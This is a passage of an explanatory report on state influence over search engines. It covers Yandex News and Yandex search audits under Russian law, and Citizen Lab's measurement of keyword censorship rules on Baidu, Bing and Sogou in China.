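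Yandex is therefore probably best described as a private company whose owners need the Kremlin's approval and have little to gain from defying it. Its ownership does not show whether it does only what the law demands or favours the state's version of events without being told to, but comparing its search results with those of other engines might settle the question.

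## Yandex News and Yandex search results compared with Google's

Yandex's news service shows most clearly what Russian law required of the company and what the company did beyond that. Until 2022, the Yandex home page carried five news headlines directly above the search box. About 20 million people a day saw them in 2017, according to company figures cited in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021). Google puts no headlines on its search page. On Yandex, even someone looking up a train timetable saw the news, which helps to explain the Kremlin's interest in the headlines.

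### The law on news aggregators

A news aggregator collects articles from many outlets, groups those about the same event and ranks the groups. Yandex launched its aggregator, Yandex News, in 2004. The company said that software ranked the stories without human help, based on how often other media cited them, how recent they were and how much information they contained.

During the conflict over Crimea in 2014, Yandex News put Russian and Ukrainian headlines side by side. Tatyana Isaeva, who ran the service, recalled that a single story might call the same people separatists, militia and defenders. Yandex then ranked each country's own media higher for readers there, but that did not satisfy the authorities. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, wanted the service to register as a mass medium, which would have placed it under Roskomnadzor. In June 2016 parliament instead passed a law regulating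 news aggregators by 319 votes to none, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia State Duma Passes Law Regulating News Aggregators*.

The law took effect on 1 January 2017 and covers aggregators with more than a million users a day. According to Richter's *New Aggregators restricted in picking news* (2016), the owner must be a Russian company or citizen and is liable for the truth of information "essential for the public". The owner must also store for six months everything the service has shown and give Roskomnadzor access to it. The owner is exempt from liability only if the text repeats, word for word, an article from an outlet registered in Russia, and Roskomnadzor keeps the register of outlets. According to Mondaq's *Duties of news aggregators owners in Russia from 1 January 2017*, owners must check important information before they distribute it and stop distributing it immediately when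 the regulator tells them to.

DW's *Stifling the press* reports that Yandex threatened to close the service if the bill passed, because it had no editors to check the 100,000 or so articles that arrived each day. A company's first offence carries a fine of 600,000 roubles (about $9,200 at the time), which is small next to Yandex's 2015 revenue of 60 billion roubles. But if one article in 10,000 contained a false statement that the regulator chose to punish, Yandex would pay ten fines a day, or about 2.2 billion roubles a year at that rate. Yandex dropped every unregistered source from the headlines, which cost far less.

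Meduza, the BBC's Russian service and the independent Russian site Mediazona disappeared from the home page. Wijermars, in *Russia's law 'On News Aggregators'*, calls this a mechanism of indirect media control, because the state could now shape the news feed through its existing power over outlets. Officials no longer had to call Yandex to get a newspaper off the home page, since revoking the paper's registration would have the same effect.

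The exemption depends on whether an outlet is registered, regardless of whether its reports are true. In August 2019 Kommersant, a registered newspaper, wrongly reported that parliament was considering a general ban on old vehicles. The story stayed at the top of Yandex News after deputies denied it, and one of them accused Yandex of "foreign interference".

### Fifteen outlets

Registration alone does not explain why so few outlets reached the home page. Daucé and Loveluck counted 7,107 sources in Yandex's public database in December 2019. They copied the home-page headlines every two hours throughout June 2020, and all 3,011 came from only 14 outlets. When they continued until December, the same 14 supplied every headline. The state owned five of them (RIA Novosti, RT, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, TASS and Vesti), which provided about 37% of the headlines in June. The researchers judged that most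 of the private ones belonged to owners loyal to the Kremlin.

No fifteenth outlet appeared in seven months, which looks more like a fixed list than the result of an impartial formula. An impartial formula would also favour a few large newsrooms, because they publish first and others cite them, and ten of the 14 were among the 14 most cited media in Russia that month, according to the monitoring company Medialogia. But a formula would normally include a smaller outlet now and then. Daucé and Loveluck point to a month-long count of the news box in Google's American results, in which 20 sources supplied just over half of 6,302 links and more than 650 others supplied the rest.

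Former Yandex employees described such a list to Reiter in 2022 for the Meduza investigation *Toxic assets* (2022). A machine-learning specialist at Yandex had found by accident in 2019 that the top headlines came from a "white list" of 15 outlets. Reiter's sources named 13 of them, and 11 of those are among the 14 that Daucé and Loveluck had counted. The match is strong evidence that the list existed, because Daucé and Loveluck had published their count a year before the former employees spoke.

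The list followed years of bargaining between Yandex and the Kremlin. In 2008 Kremlin officials asked Yandex to show only articles from approved sources and to give them access to the home page "in the event of war". Yandex's managers talked their way out of it. In 2015 Timur Prokopenko, of the presidential administration, proposed approving at most three to five outlets. A Yandex employee who helped compile the list told Reiter that the two sides settled on 15 of the 50 most cited outlets, and that some of these ranked outside the top 20 and were included because the administration liked them. Yandex put the list into use in 2016. It kept the business news outlet RBK on it against the administration's wishes, but the list left out the newspaper Novaya Gazeta and the radio station Ekho Moskvy, both independent and registered.

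Yandex did not confirm any of this. It told Reiter that an algorithm chose the stories by how many articles covered an event, how fast they appeared and how much they interested readers. That may well be true, since an algorithm can still rank stories from a list of 15 sources. Lev Gershenzon, who ran the service until 2012, reminded Yandex's managers in a public letter in March 2022 that no Russian law stopped them from putting an article from Novaya Gazeta among the top stories. The exemption for registered outlets supports his point. Yandex did more in its news service than the law required, though under pressure from officials.

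### The sale to VK

The invasion of Ukraine raised the audience of Yandex News from 8.9 million visitors a day in January 2022 to 14 million in March. At a weekly meeting, employees asked managers to take the headlines off the home page. Yelena Bunina, then chief executive, replied that if it did, Yandex would get "10 minutes of glory" and then cease to exist.

Reiter's sources thought Yandex could not close Yandex News, because they expected that doing so would lead to inspections, prosecutions or nationalisation. A source close to the presidential administration confirmed that nationalisation was a possibility. Selling the service to a buyer the Kremlin trusted was safer. On 28 April Yandex announced that it would sell Yandex News to the internet company VK, together with Zen, a feed of recommended articles and blogs. Zen had also become a burden. According to three of Reiter's sources,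 a body set up by Moscow's city government had asked Yandex to remove "fake news" from its blogs, and two Yandex employees said the complaints particularly concerned the opposition politician Ilya Yashin.

Yandex says talks about the sale began in late 2021, but sources close to both companies told Reiter that nobody had discussed it before the war. The companies signed a binding agreement in August 2022, according to The Moscow Times (2022), and completed the sale in September, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*. VK also got the address yandex.ru. By May 2024, anyone who typed it landed on VK's dzen.ru, which looked much like the old Yandex home page, while Yandex itself had moved to ya.ru, according to *The Sad Fate of Yandex* (Kravets-Meinke, 2024). VK therefore benefited from people's habit of reading headlines at yandex.ru. VK's chief executive is the son of Sergei Kiriyenko, the official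 who, Reiter's sources said, had already been overseeing the news on Yandex.

### Four possible causes of a gap in search results

Yandex kept its search engine, and no former employee has described a white list for its results. Evidence about state influence on them comes mostly from comparisons with Google, which are hard to interpret because the two engines can differ for several reasons.

| Possible cause | What an audit should find |
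|---|---|
| Legal delisting | Blocked sites are missing in Russia and return when the query comes from abroad |
| Biased source pool | Google's Russian-language results lean the same way |
| Weak spam control | Yandex also does worse on subjects of no interest to the state |
| Deliberate demotion | A gap remains on sensitive subjects after allowing for everything else |

Several causes can operate at once, and blocking a site can also lower its ranking, even for people outside Russia.

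### Protests in 2017 and Smart Voting in 2021

On 26 March 2017 Russia had its largest opposition protests in more than five years, and Yandex's five headlines barely mentioned them. The next day two researchers began collecting search results about the protests, and they continued for twenty months. On 105 occasions they entered nine Russian queries, including "protests" and "anti-corruption rallies", into the web and news searches of both Yandex and Google. They kept the top five results each time, 30,471 in all. They used software to check whether each page mentioned the protests, and sorted the news sites and blogs by whether they ever criticised Putin.

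The share of web search results that mentioned the protests was generally higher on Google than on Yandex, with a gap of 23 percentage points in the first week and 7 points afterwards. The two engines' web results came from similar kinds of sites, with sites critical of Putin supplying 34% of Google's results and 31% of Yandex's. In news search, those sites supplied 49% of Google's results and 26% of Yandex's. Much of this gap probably comes from the aggregator law, which did not apply to Google News because its Russian audience was below a million a day.

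Over twenty months, Yandex's top five web results for "demonstrations" never included a page about the protests. Nearly all were encyclopedia articles about the meaning of the word. Censorship of general search terms would produce this result. It would keep the news from people who had not heard of the protests, while those who knew to search for "anti-corruption rallies" could still find it. But a search engine that treats a single noun as a request for a definition would produce the same result. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by also searching for a politically neutral news event, such as a flood, but all nine of their queries concerned the protests.

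The Smart Voting case of 2021 began with a known court order. Smart Voting was Alexei Navalny's project for telling opposition voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. In July, a company called Woolintertrade registered the name as its trademark and then went to court. On 3 September, two weeks before a parliamentary election, a Moscow court banned Google and Yandex from using the phrase as a search keyword. Four days later, the authorities blocked the project's website.

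Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022), in *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, tracked search results for "Smart Voting" from 10 to 20 September. Their program ran the query up to four times a day through an IP address in St Petersburg and saved the first page of results, 731 links in total. Both engines kept returning results, so neither obeyed the court order literally, and Yandex said it was unclear what the court wanted. Yandex showed only one link to the Navalny team's sites, on 13 September. Google kept showing links to those sites, which made up 22% of its links on 11 September.

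About half the links on both Yandex and Google were neutral. Nearly all of Google's remaining links favoured Smart Voting, while on Yandex critical pages outnumbered favourable ones throughout. Some of the critical pages repeated an official's claim that Smart Voting was connected with the Pentagon. Google also linked to pages promoting conspiracy claims, which made up 16% of its links on 11 September.

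Russian law is enough to explain why Yandex omitted Navalny's sites, because search engines must remove sites that Roskomnadzor has blocked. Makhortykh and colleagues also interpret the omission mainly as compliance with the blocking rules. Blogs, usually anonymous and often pro-Kremlin, took the place of those sites and made up between 20% and 40% of Yandex's top links, while Google returned only a few. No law required Yandex to promote them, so either its ranking was easy to manipulate or somebody at the company wanted the blogs there. The audit cannot show which, because it covered one query and began after both the court order and the block. A week of results from August would have shown whether the blogs were already near the top.

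### Searching for the war from different countries

The simplest test for legal delisting is to run the same search from different countries. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did this with Yandex in March 2022, three weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* reports that searches for "BBC.com" and "Facebook.com" from a Russian address returned nothing. From an American address, the "Facebook.com" search returned 932,000 results. Yandex told users in Russia who searched for "war in Ukraine" that some links were missing because of Russian legislation.

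Legal delisting explains only part of the difference between Yandex's results and Google's. When DFRLab searched Yandex from an American IP address, blocked sites reappeared but ranked lower than on Google. BBC Monitoring ran dozens of searches between June and October 2022 and found much the same. When it set its connection to Russia and searched Yandex for Bucha, the town where Russian troops had killed hundreds of civilians, the first page showed nine results. Three were anonymous blog posts denying Russian involvement, and the other six contained no independent reporting. With the connection set to Britain, an occasional independent source appeared in Yandex's Russian-language results, but pro-Kremlin sources still dominated. Google's results for a user in Russia mixed pro-Kremlin outlets with independent and Western ones.

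Yandex told the BBC that its search showed whatever was available on the internet apart from blocked sites, and denied any human interference in the ranking. Two search specialists from the marketing firm GA Agency suggested other causes. They found signs of artificial links to an obscure news site that ranked high, a common trick for raising a site's position. They also thought many Russians might be clicking on flattering accounts of their army, which would push those pages up if Yandex counts visits in its ranking.

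The image results for Bucha became the best-known example. In early April 2022, when photographs of bodies in the streets were on front pages around the world, Yandex's image search showed only pleasant views of the town. The company's press service told Reiter that it gives recent pictures low priority in searches for place names, because people usually want to see what a place looks like. DFRLab's results from the previous month are consistent with this explanation. None of the first fifteen pictures Yandex returned for "Ukraine" dated from 2022, and most came from older articles and tourism sites. But Ukraine and Bucha are both politically sensitive, so these results don't establish whether Yandex treats all place names this way. Neither Reiter nor DFRLab reports testing the explanation with a search for a place elsewhere, such as a town that had just suffered an earthquake.

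### Flat earth and other conspiracy theories

Some of Yandex's weak results have little to do with Russian politics. Researchers at the University of Zurich led by Aleksandra Urman sent six English queries to five search engines from three locations on two dates. The queries were "9/11", "George Soros", "Illuminati", "QAnon", "flat earth" and "new world order". The Moscow Times reported that about 65% of Yandex's first-page results promoted conspiracy theories, compared with between 25% and 40% for Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and almost none for Google. Yandex was the only engine that returned no scientific or research sites.

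The Kremlin might like some of these stories, such as those about George Soros, the American financier, but it has no obvious reason to promote the claim that the earth is flat. Weak quality control is the simpler explanation, at least for results in English, because few people use Yandex in English and it therefore has few clicks to learn from.

A later and much larger audit, *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues, 2025), supports this. Between April and June 2024, the researchers sent about 1,300 queries on gay and transgender issues to Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, in the local language, from cities in Britain, Germany and France. They judged each result by its website's credibility score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Yandex and Mojeek returned more than eight times as many low-credibility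 results as Google and Bing.

Mojeek is a small independent British engine that favours lesser-known websites, and the Kremlin has no influence over it. Its results show that an engine can return a lot of unreliable material without state interference, so a high count of dubious pages on Yandex is poor evidence of political control. Political control is still possible, since two engines can be equally bad for different reasons, and hostility to gay rights is a Russian government position.

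### Where Google did no better

Some audits have found little difference between the engines, or a difference in the opposite direction. Dergacheva (2022) reports in *The limits of compromise* that Zavadski and Toepfl compared Google and Yandex on events in Russian history and found that their results did not differ much. Neither engine returned accounts that departed from the dominant version. Dergacheva attributes this to the way search engines generally measure relevance, which favours encyclopedias and large media, and in Russia the large media are close to the state. The subject probably matters too, because the pages about an old event are settled, whereas the 2017 protests and the Bucha killings were recent, and officials had a reason to influence what people saw in the first days.

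In *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?*, Erhardt and Khanna (2023) compared Google and Yandex results for the queries that trended on Google in Russia each day from December 2021 to 1 March 2022. Six outlets that they class as state-controlled, including RIA Novosti, TASS and RT, supplied 7.74% of Google's first-page results and 3.73% of Yandex's.

Google seems to show more state articles than Yandex mainly because it shows more news of every kind. Erhardt and Khanna also counted five other outlets, including the BBC and Novaya Gazeta, and these appeared 3.45 times as often on Google as on Yandex. State outlets appeared four times as often as those five on Google and seven times as often on Yandex. So Yandex users saw fewer state articles, but the news articles they did see were more likely to come from the state. These figures may understate the contrast, because one of the five "control"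 outlets, the news agency Interfax, was also among the 14 on Yandex's home page.

That study counted only a handful of known outlets, so it would have missed much of the material, including the anonymous blogs that filled Yandex's results on Smart Voting. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, instead assessed the content of the pages. They took twenty recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe, and wrote a loaded query and a neutral one for each in nine languages. Scripts in six countries outside Russia sent the queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024. Trained coders then read 2,183 of the resulting pages in English translation and judged whether each supported the narrative.

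Overall, 18% did, with 36% for Russian, 20% for English and 8% for Hindi. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages because many were on mainstream sites. The coders disagreed fairly often, and about half of the pages came from loaded queries, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The contrast between languages is more informative because the same forty questions were used in each. It suggests that the available Russian text leans towards the Kremlin, which would affect any engine that searches it. These rates combine all four engines, so they do not show whether Yandex was worse than Google.

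In *Beyond Neutrality*, the Russian scholars Khramova and Mingazov (2025) compared Google and Yandex in Russian, English and Turkish on concepts such as "soft power". They concluded that both engines present a particular view of the world, which varies with the language of the query and the political context.

Gershenzon, the former head of Yandex News, studied the outlets that appeared in Google News and in Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles that comes with Android phones. In an EUvsDiSiNFO interview, *The Majority of Russians See The World Very Different*, he said that Google had removed some notorious propaganda outlets after the invasion but still sent readers to dozens of less-known ones. He also said that Discover reached more than 80% of Russians, so Google's recommendations may have mattered more than its search results. Gershenzon was launching a rival aggregator at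 the time and had an interest in criticising Google, but his claim is relevant because most audits of Yandex use Google as the benchmark.

### Signs of deliberate demotion

Two episodes are hard to explain without some intervention, and the better-documented one concerns Navalny. Daucé and Loveluck recount that in April 2020 the Russian website TJournal noticed that searches for his name on Yandex's search engine and news service returned only negative material. Yandex answered that the priority for negative publications was an "experiment". There is no obvious commercial reason for an experiment that favours hostile articles about a single politician, although search engines run experiments all the time. Yandex's answer also amounts to an admission that the slant came from the company and not from the available pages.

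The other case concerns Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television who walked into a live news broadcast in March 2022 with a sign against the war. DFRLab searched for her name on Yandex and found no pictures or video of her. It then uploaded a widely used screenshot of the protest, and Yandex found no copies, although investigators value its image search for this kind of task. Yandex's explanation for its Bucha results was about places, so it doesn't apply to a search for a person. Blocking in Russia doesn't explain the result either, because DFRLab searched from an American address. A slow index still could, as DFRLab published its findings less than three weeks after the broadcast.

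Several specialists told the BBC that large-scale manipulation from inside Yandex was unlikely because it would be too complicated. Changing the results for one name or one picture is much easier. Such a change might last only a few days, and an audit with a fixed list of queries would catch it only by luck.

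## Censorship rules in Baidu and Bing in China

In China, Baidu and Bing apply keyword rules to each query, and researchers can extract many of those rules word for word. Each company writes its own rules, and their lists differ a good deal. Audits of Yandex are less conclusive because a low ranking there can have many causes.

### How a company becomes a censor

Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users see. According to Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), the full study behind the figure of 60,000 rules, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security monitor the platforms, and a company they judge to control content badly can be fined or lose its licence. The state thereby delegates censorship to private firms, an arrangement called "self-discipline".

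The prohibitions are vague. Rules from 1997 banned content that injures the reputation of state organs, and rules from 2020 told producers to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". Companies must also follow political guidelines that do not appear in any law. The targets also change. Annual clean-up campaigns began in 2013 with pornography, and by 2021 they covered "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. Search engineers can't turn such wording into a list of keywords, so the safest course is to block more than the state would probably ask for.

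The CAC also invites the public to report forbidden content, and the authorities publish the number of reports for each platform. In 2021, 53 million of the 166 million reports were about the microblogging site Weibo and 26 million were about Baidu. In ten announcements that Citizen Lab found, pornography made up at least half of the reports and political content between 8% and 29%.

The state has also bought small stakes in some firms. The CAC and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund, and in 2020 a subsidiary of the fund bought 1% of Weibo's main Chinese operating company for about 10.7 million yuan. The subsidiary can appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content. In 2021 the fund acquired 1% of a ByteDance unit that holds licences for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and also received one of three board seats. By contrast, Sberbank's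 golden share in Yandex never gave the bank a say over content.

Baidu isn't one of the well-known cases of the Chinese state taking a stake in a company, and its founder, Robin Li, controls most of the shareholder votes. No Chinese official sits on Microsoft's board. Both companies still filter their search results, so legal liability seems to be enough to make them censor without a state stake.

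Search engines can also censor more selectively than China's national firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Because most sites now encrypt their traffic, the firewall generally has to block a whole site or leave it open, while a search engine can hide a site for one topic and show it for another. Search filtering is also harder to notice, since it may leave no sign, whereas the firewall produces a connection error. An older comparison by the scholar Min Jiang, which the review *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) recounts, found 171 inaccessible links on Baidu and 400 on Google among 3,160 search results. Baidu's users therefore had less reason to suspect censorship than Google's users, who ran into more dead links and could guess why.

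### How to find a rule

Citizen Lab tested for censorship with "truisms", queries that return no results only if a rule blocks them. On Baidu, it searched for pages on addresses ending in com.cn that did *not* contain the suspect phrase, which describes a vast number of pages. Baidu's search program applies the "not", but its filter only scans the query for forbidden words and blocks all results if it finds one. Bing's filter ignored phrases that followed a "not", so there Citizen Lab searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the suspect phrase.

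To detect whether a phrase limited results to a list of authorised domains, a further test required all results to come from microsoft.com. The site is popular and reachable in China but unlikely to be on a list of approved news sources. If a phrase returned results in the ordinary test but none in this one, it had triggered a restriction to approved sites.

The group then used a program to find the words that triggered the rule. The program cut the second half of the passage and searched again. If the remaining text still triggered the rule, the program cut more; otherwise it restored part of the text. Each search halves the range, so about five searches locate the end of a keyword in a passage of 32 Chinese characters (2⁵ = 32). The program found the beginning the same way, then checked whether the keyword triggered the rule alone or only in combination with other words. It ran the procedure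 twice more over three hours, because the engines sometimes returned nothing by accident.

### One query on two engines

On 17 March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, and Xi Jinping visited him in Russia within days. Someone in Shanghai might then have searched for "arrest warrant Putin Xi Jinping".

Baidu had a rule with exactly those three terms, and it blocked all results. Without Xi's name, the query would not have triggered this rule, though it might have triggered another.

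The same search on Bing would have triggered a much broader rule. A few weeks earlier, Citizen Lab had found that Bing restricted every query containing the character 习 (Xi), the president's surname. Bing would have shown only pages from its list of authorised domains, presented as an ordinary page of results, and the user would probably have found articles about a successful state visit. In Citizen Lab's tests, the list contained 92 domains, 82 of them officially approved news sites.

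The softer method suits both the state and the company. Users are less likely to notice it, and someone who still gets a page of links has less reason to try a competitor. The three web search engines in the study (Sogou, another Chinese engine, was the third) rarely blocked a person's name outright:

| | Baidu | Bing | Sogou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names under some rule, of 18,863 tested | 219 | 189 | 282 |
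| Names that returned nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Main authorised-domain lists | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Domains on each list | 70 and 301 | 92 | 13, 24, 59 and 67 |

The lists come from a separate test of 326 domains, using 83 names that all three engines restricted. Oddly, Baidu allowed results from its own site but not from the Ministry of Commerce for Li Keqiang, then China's premier, while for the late Hong Kong democracy campaigner Szeto Wah it allowed the ministry's results but not its own. More sensitive names did not get shorter lists. When a query contained both Li's and Szeto's names, Baidu applied Li's list whichever name came first. It seems to check its rules in a fixed order and stop at the first match. This could help researchers trace copying, because two companies are very unlikely to arrive independently at many of the same rules in the same order.

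### Names, old blacklists and the day's news

Citizen Lab collected the rules in three experiments. In October 2022 it tested 18,863 names of people who had well-read Wikipedia articles and were searched for fairly often on Bing. Of these, 1,054 names, or about one in 18, triggered a rule on at least one of the eight platforms. Weibo restricted the most names, 474. Most of the people were politically sensitive, but the rules also affected some unrelated people. Weibo restricted the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because the Chinese spelling of his name contains "Winnie", and Winnie the Pooh is commonly used to mock Xi Jinping. Bing restricted an actress whose surname was also Xi.

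Baidu and Sogou completely blocked the same two names: Xi Mingze, the president's daughter, and Xu Xiaodong, a mixed martial arts fighter with anti-China views. Xu is a much less obvious choice. The two companies may have drawn on a common list. Citizen Lab's earlier research found that Chinese firms compile their own blacklists, which overlap little on average, but that software developers have taken such lists to new jobs.

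In the next experiment, in February 2023, the group joined 505,903 keywords from thousands of known Chinese blacklists into one long text and fed it to the platforms piece by piece. They found 60,774 distinct rules on seven platforms. Douyin is not among the seven because it kept banning the testers. The method is efficient, but it mostly finds rules against content that some company had already chosen to censor.

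The last experiment can catch new topics. From 1 January 2023, the group's program checked 16 news feeds every minute and tested each article. The feeds ranged from People's Daily to Radio Free Asia and were in Mandarin, Cantonese, Tibetan and Uyghur. By 2 April the program had found 1,493 further rules on Baidu and 4,438 on Sogou. Many could have been old, unnoticed rules, but others had to be recent. Weibo restricted "Chinese spy balloon" after the United States shot one down in February, and Sogou restricted a query combining the phrases "a year after invading Ukraine" and "Russia depends on China".

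### Was Bing stricter than Baidu?

Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Citizen Lab concluded that Bing censored politics and religion more. The number of rules is a poor measure of censorship because one broad rule can censor as much as hundreds of narrow ones. For example, Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character Xi, many of them aimed at puns on the president's name, while Bing had a single rule that covered them all.

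To compare how broadly the engines censored, the group gave each rule an "impact score", the number of web pages containing all its keywords. It took the page counts from Bing in Canada, where it knew of no Chinese filtering of results. By this measure, Sogou censored the most of the three engines, and Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall. Bing censored more than Baidu on politics and religion, but less on pornography, illicit goods and other crime.

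The character Xi also occurs in everyday words such as those for "study" and "habit", so Bing's single rule must cover a huge number of harmless pages. But the group noticed that the characters next to a keyword sometimes determined whether Bing applied a rule. If Bing let "study" through, the score overstates its political censorship. The score also counts pages rather than the searches people make.

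An older investigation supports the conclusion without relying on such a score. In 2014 the researcher Xia Chu ran more than 30,000 queries from inside and outside China, and GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, verified the results in *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*. Bing hid 329 whole sites and at least 1,593 individual pages. These included the blog of He Weifang, a pro-democracy legal scholar, though its Chinese host kept it online and Baidu still listed it. Bing also hid the Japanese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish editions of Wikipedia. Microsoft restored all five after GreatFire complained, so the government probably hadn't specifically ordered their removal.

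Microsoft told Fox News in 2023 that it had not yet fully analysed Citizen Lab's findings. A year later it told Bloomberg that Bing was "the least censored search engine in China", that it removed results only in response to a narrow legal order, and that it regularly pushed back. Bing was the least censored of the three engines that Citizen Lab compared by total impact score, but not on political and religious subjects. Its rule against a surname is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that the orders are narrow.

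### Why a foreign firm might overcomply

The explanation for Bing's over-filtering with the most direct support is that Microsoft feared the site would be blocked again. Microsoft launched Bing in China on 1 June 2009, three days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the site went offline almost immediately. Engineers suspected a crash until officials told them the government had blocked it. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that Microsoft then chose to over-filter because that was easier than having Bing go offline again.

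In January 2019, Bing became unreachable in China. Entrepreneur, citing the Financial Times, attributed the outage to a government order, but Fortune (2019), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that a technical mistake had caused it. In December 2021, the government made Bing switch off its search suggestions in China for 30 days.

Cost probably plays a part as well, because keeping up with hundreds of puns on Xi's name takes staff who follow Chinese politics daily, and a blanket rule doesn't. A blanket rule also spoils more searches, but that hurts Bing less than it would hurt Baidu, which depends on search. Bing had 6.7% of Chinese search users in March 2022, and it reaches many of them as the default in Microsoft's browser, Edge. This fits the view of experts whom Chiu (2024) consulted for the technology magazine Rest of World, that Chinese firms have a motive to censor less severely.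 Officials may also demand more of foreign companies in private, which no test of search results could reveal.

Microsoft had reasons to keep Bing in China despite the criticism. Bloomberg's sources said that Bing is built into Windows and that many of the company's core engineers, including those who work on the international version, are in China. In March 2024 US Senator Mark Warner urged Microsoft to consider withdrawing Bing (Gallagher, 2024, *US Senator Urges Microsoft to Pull Bing Out of China*). Google had already withdrawn its search engine in 2010.

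### What Bing suggests in North America

Bing's rules for search results apply only in mainland China, but Chinese censorship has also affected searches elsewhere. In spring 2021 people in the United States and Europe who searched Bing for "tank man", the protester who blocked a column of tanks in 1989, got no results. Microsoft blamed "accidental human error". Bloomberg reported that the company had applied its Chinese filter worldwide by mistake.

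That December, for *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, Knockel and Ruan (2022) tested Bing's search suggestions for about 105,000 names from Wikipedia. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it, even when they typed nearly all of it, although people in the country being tested had searched for it at least 35 times in six months. For American users with Bing set to English, 32 names in Chinese characters counted as censored, and 30 of them belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China. Among 120 randomly chosen names that Bing did suggest, only 11 belonged to such people. The probability of such a gap arising by chance is less than one in a billion billion.

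The result was much weaker for names in English letters. Of the censored names, 11 of 641 were sensitive in China, against 1 of 120 others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the censored names were related to pornography, and some, such as Dick Cheney's, were censored by accident. But in a test of all 366 days of the year, only "june fourth", the date of the Tiananmen massacre, got no suggestions in the American version.

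Bing probably censors search suggestions by fetching a long list of candidates, deleting those that match a forbidden pattern and showing the first eight that remain. When Knockel and Ruan typed "xi", Bing offered eight suggestions, none of them about Xi Jinping. When they typed "xi j", it offered no suggestions, probably because every candidate was about Xi and the filter deleted them all.

Knockel and Ruan doubted that Microsoft was censoring Americans to please Beijing, because the missing names changed over time, which looks more like a malfunction. Bing's American and Chinese suggestions overlapped heavily, so data shaped by Chinese users' searches may have affected the American suggestions. That cannot fully explain the missing names, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for Xi Jinping. Microsoft replied on 17 May 2022 that it had found and fixed a misconfiguration.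 The researchers ran their test of dates the next day.

Suggestions can also lead people to a subject. Before the 30-day shutdown of suggestions in China, Bing's Chinese suggestions for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, included "Falun Gong dangers" and "When was Falun Gong banned by the state?" During the four weeks without suggestions, Bing recorded no searches for any of these phrases. Few people seem to have typed them unprompted, but the evidence is inconclusive because Bing's figures for these phrases were erratic at other times too.

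### Measurements since 2024

In June 2024, Citizen Lab compared translation services. According to Rest of World, Bing's translator in China returned nothing for any passage that mentioned Xi Jinping, and it censored more than Baidu's and Tencent's translators. Bing's search rules are similarly blunt, but users can easily notice when an entire translation is missing.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of Baidu's search, covers its AI answers rather than its censorship rules. The researchers translated 500 real English queries into Chinese and sent them to Baidu and Google from Milan in June and July 2026. Baidu placed an AI answer on 82% of the Chinese results pages. A single Baidu address supplied 27% of the source references in those answers, against 6.6% for the most common address in Google's Chinese answers. The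 two engines shared only 103 of 3,183 source sites.

Most of these queries were about general knowledge, so the study does not test political censorship, and any company may prefer its own pages for commercial reasons. But the concentration affects what a censor needs to do, because Baidu's most common sources included its own encyclopedia, blogging platform and question-and-answer site, all of which it must already police. Content from these sites has passed through Baidu's moderation before the search engine applies any rule to the query.

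### The death of Wei Zexi

The state's most visible intervention in Baidu's results concerned medical ads in its poorly marked paid listings, which state television had attacked years earlier. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, searched Baidu for treatment and found an armed police hospital in Beijing that offered an unproven immunotherapy. His family paid about 200,000 yuan for it. Wei described the experience online before he died in April 2016, and public anger forced the authorities to act.

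A team led by the CAC spent a week investigating Baidu and concluded that selling positions had made its search results less fair. It ordered the company to stop ranking advertisers mainly by price and to limit advertisements to 30% of a page. Baidu promised a 1 billion yuan fund to compensate victims of fraud. In June it cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about a tenth.

That month the CAC also issued rules for all search services, in force from 1 August 2016. They require companies to check advertisers' credentials and label every paid result, which directly addresses what happened to Wei. They also forbid search engines to show banned content in links, summaries or suggested queries, and require companies that find such content to stop showing it, keep records and report it to the authorities. These censorship duties would not have helped Wei. The failure to protect patients gave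 the regulator a popular reason to issue rules, and it included its political demands in them.

### Baidu's results in an American court

Baidu also filters results for users outside China. Eight New York residents who wrote and filmed material supporting democracy in China tried to challenge this in the United States, seeking $16 million in damages. They accused Baidu of excluding their work from Americans' search results at the Chinese government's request.

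In March 2014 the federal judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, *Zhang v. Baidu.com*. He reasoned that a search engine makes editorial judgements when it selects and orders political material, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. The First Amendment protects such judgements, so a court cannot punish Baidu for favouring some political views over others. The same principle prevents an American government from ordering a search engine to promote the government's version of events.

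Because the judge ruled on the written claims alone, the court never examined how Baidu chose its results or what Chinese officials had asked for. The comparison with a newspaper is weakest on official demands, because an editor can normally reverse a decision to leave out an article, whereas a company in China that restores a banned page risks its licence. The rules Citizen Lab found suggest a mix of company discretion and state control, since each firm decides for itself how many puns on Xi's name to block, but not whether to protect him.

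## Google's exit from China and the pressure on it in Russia

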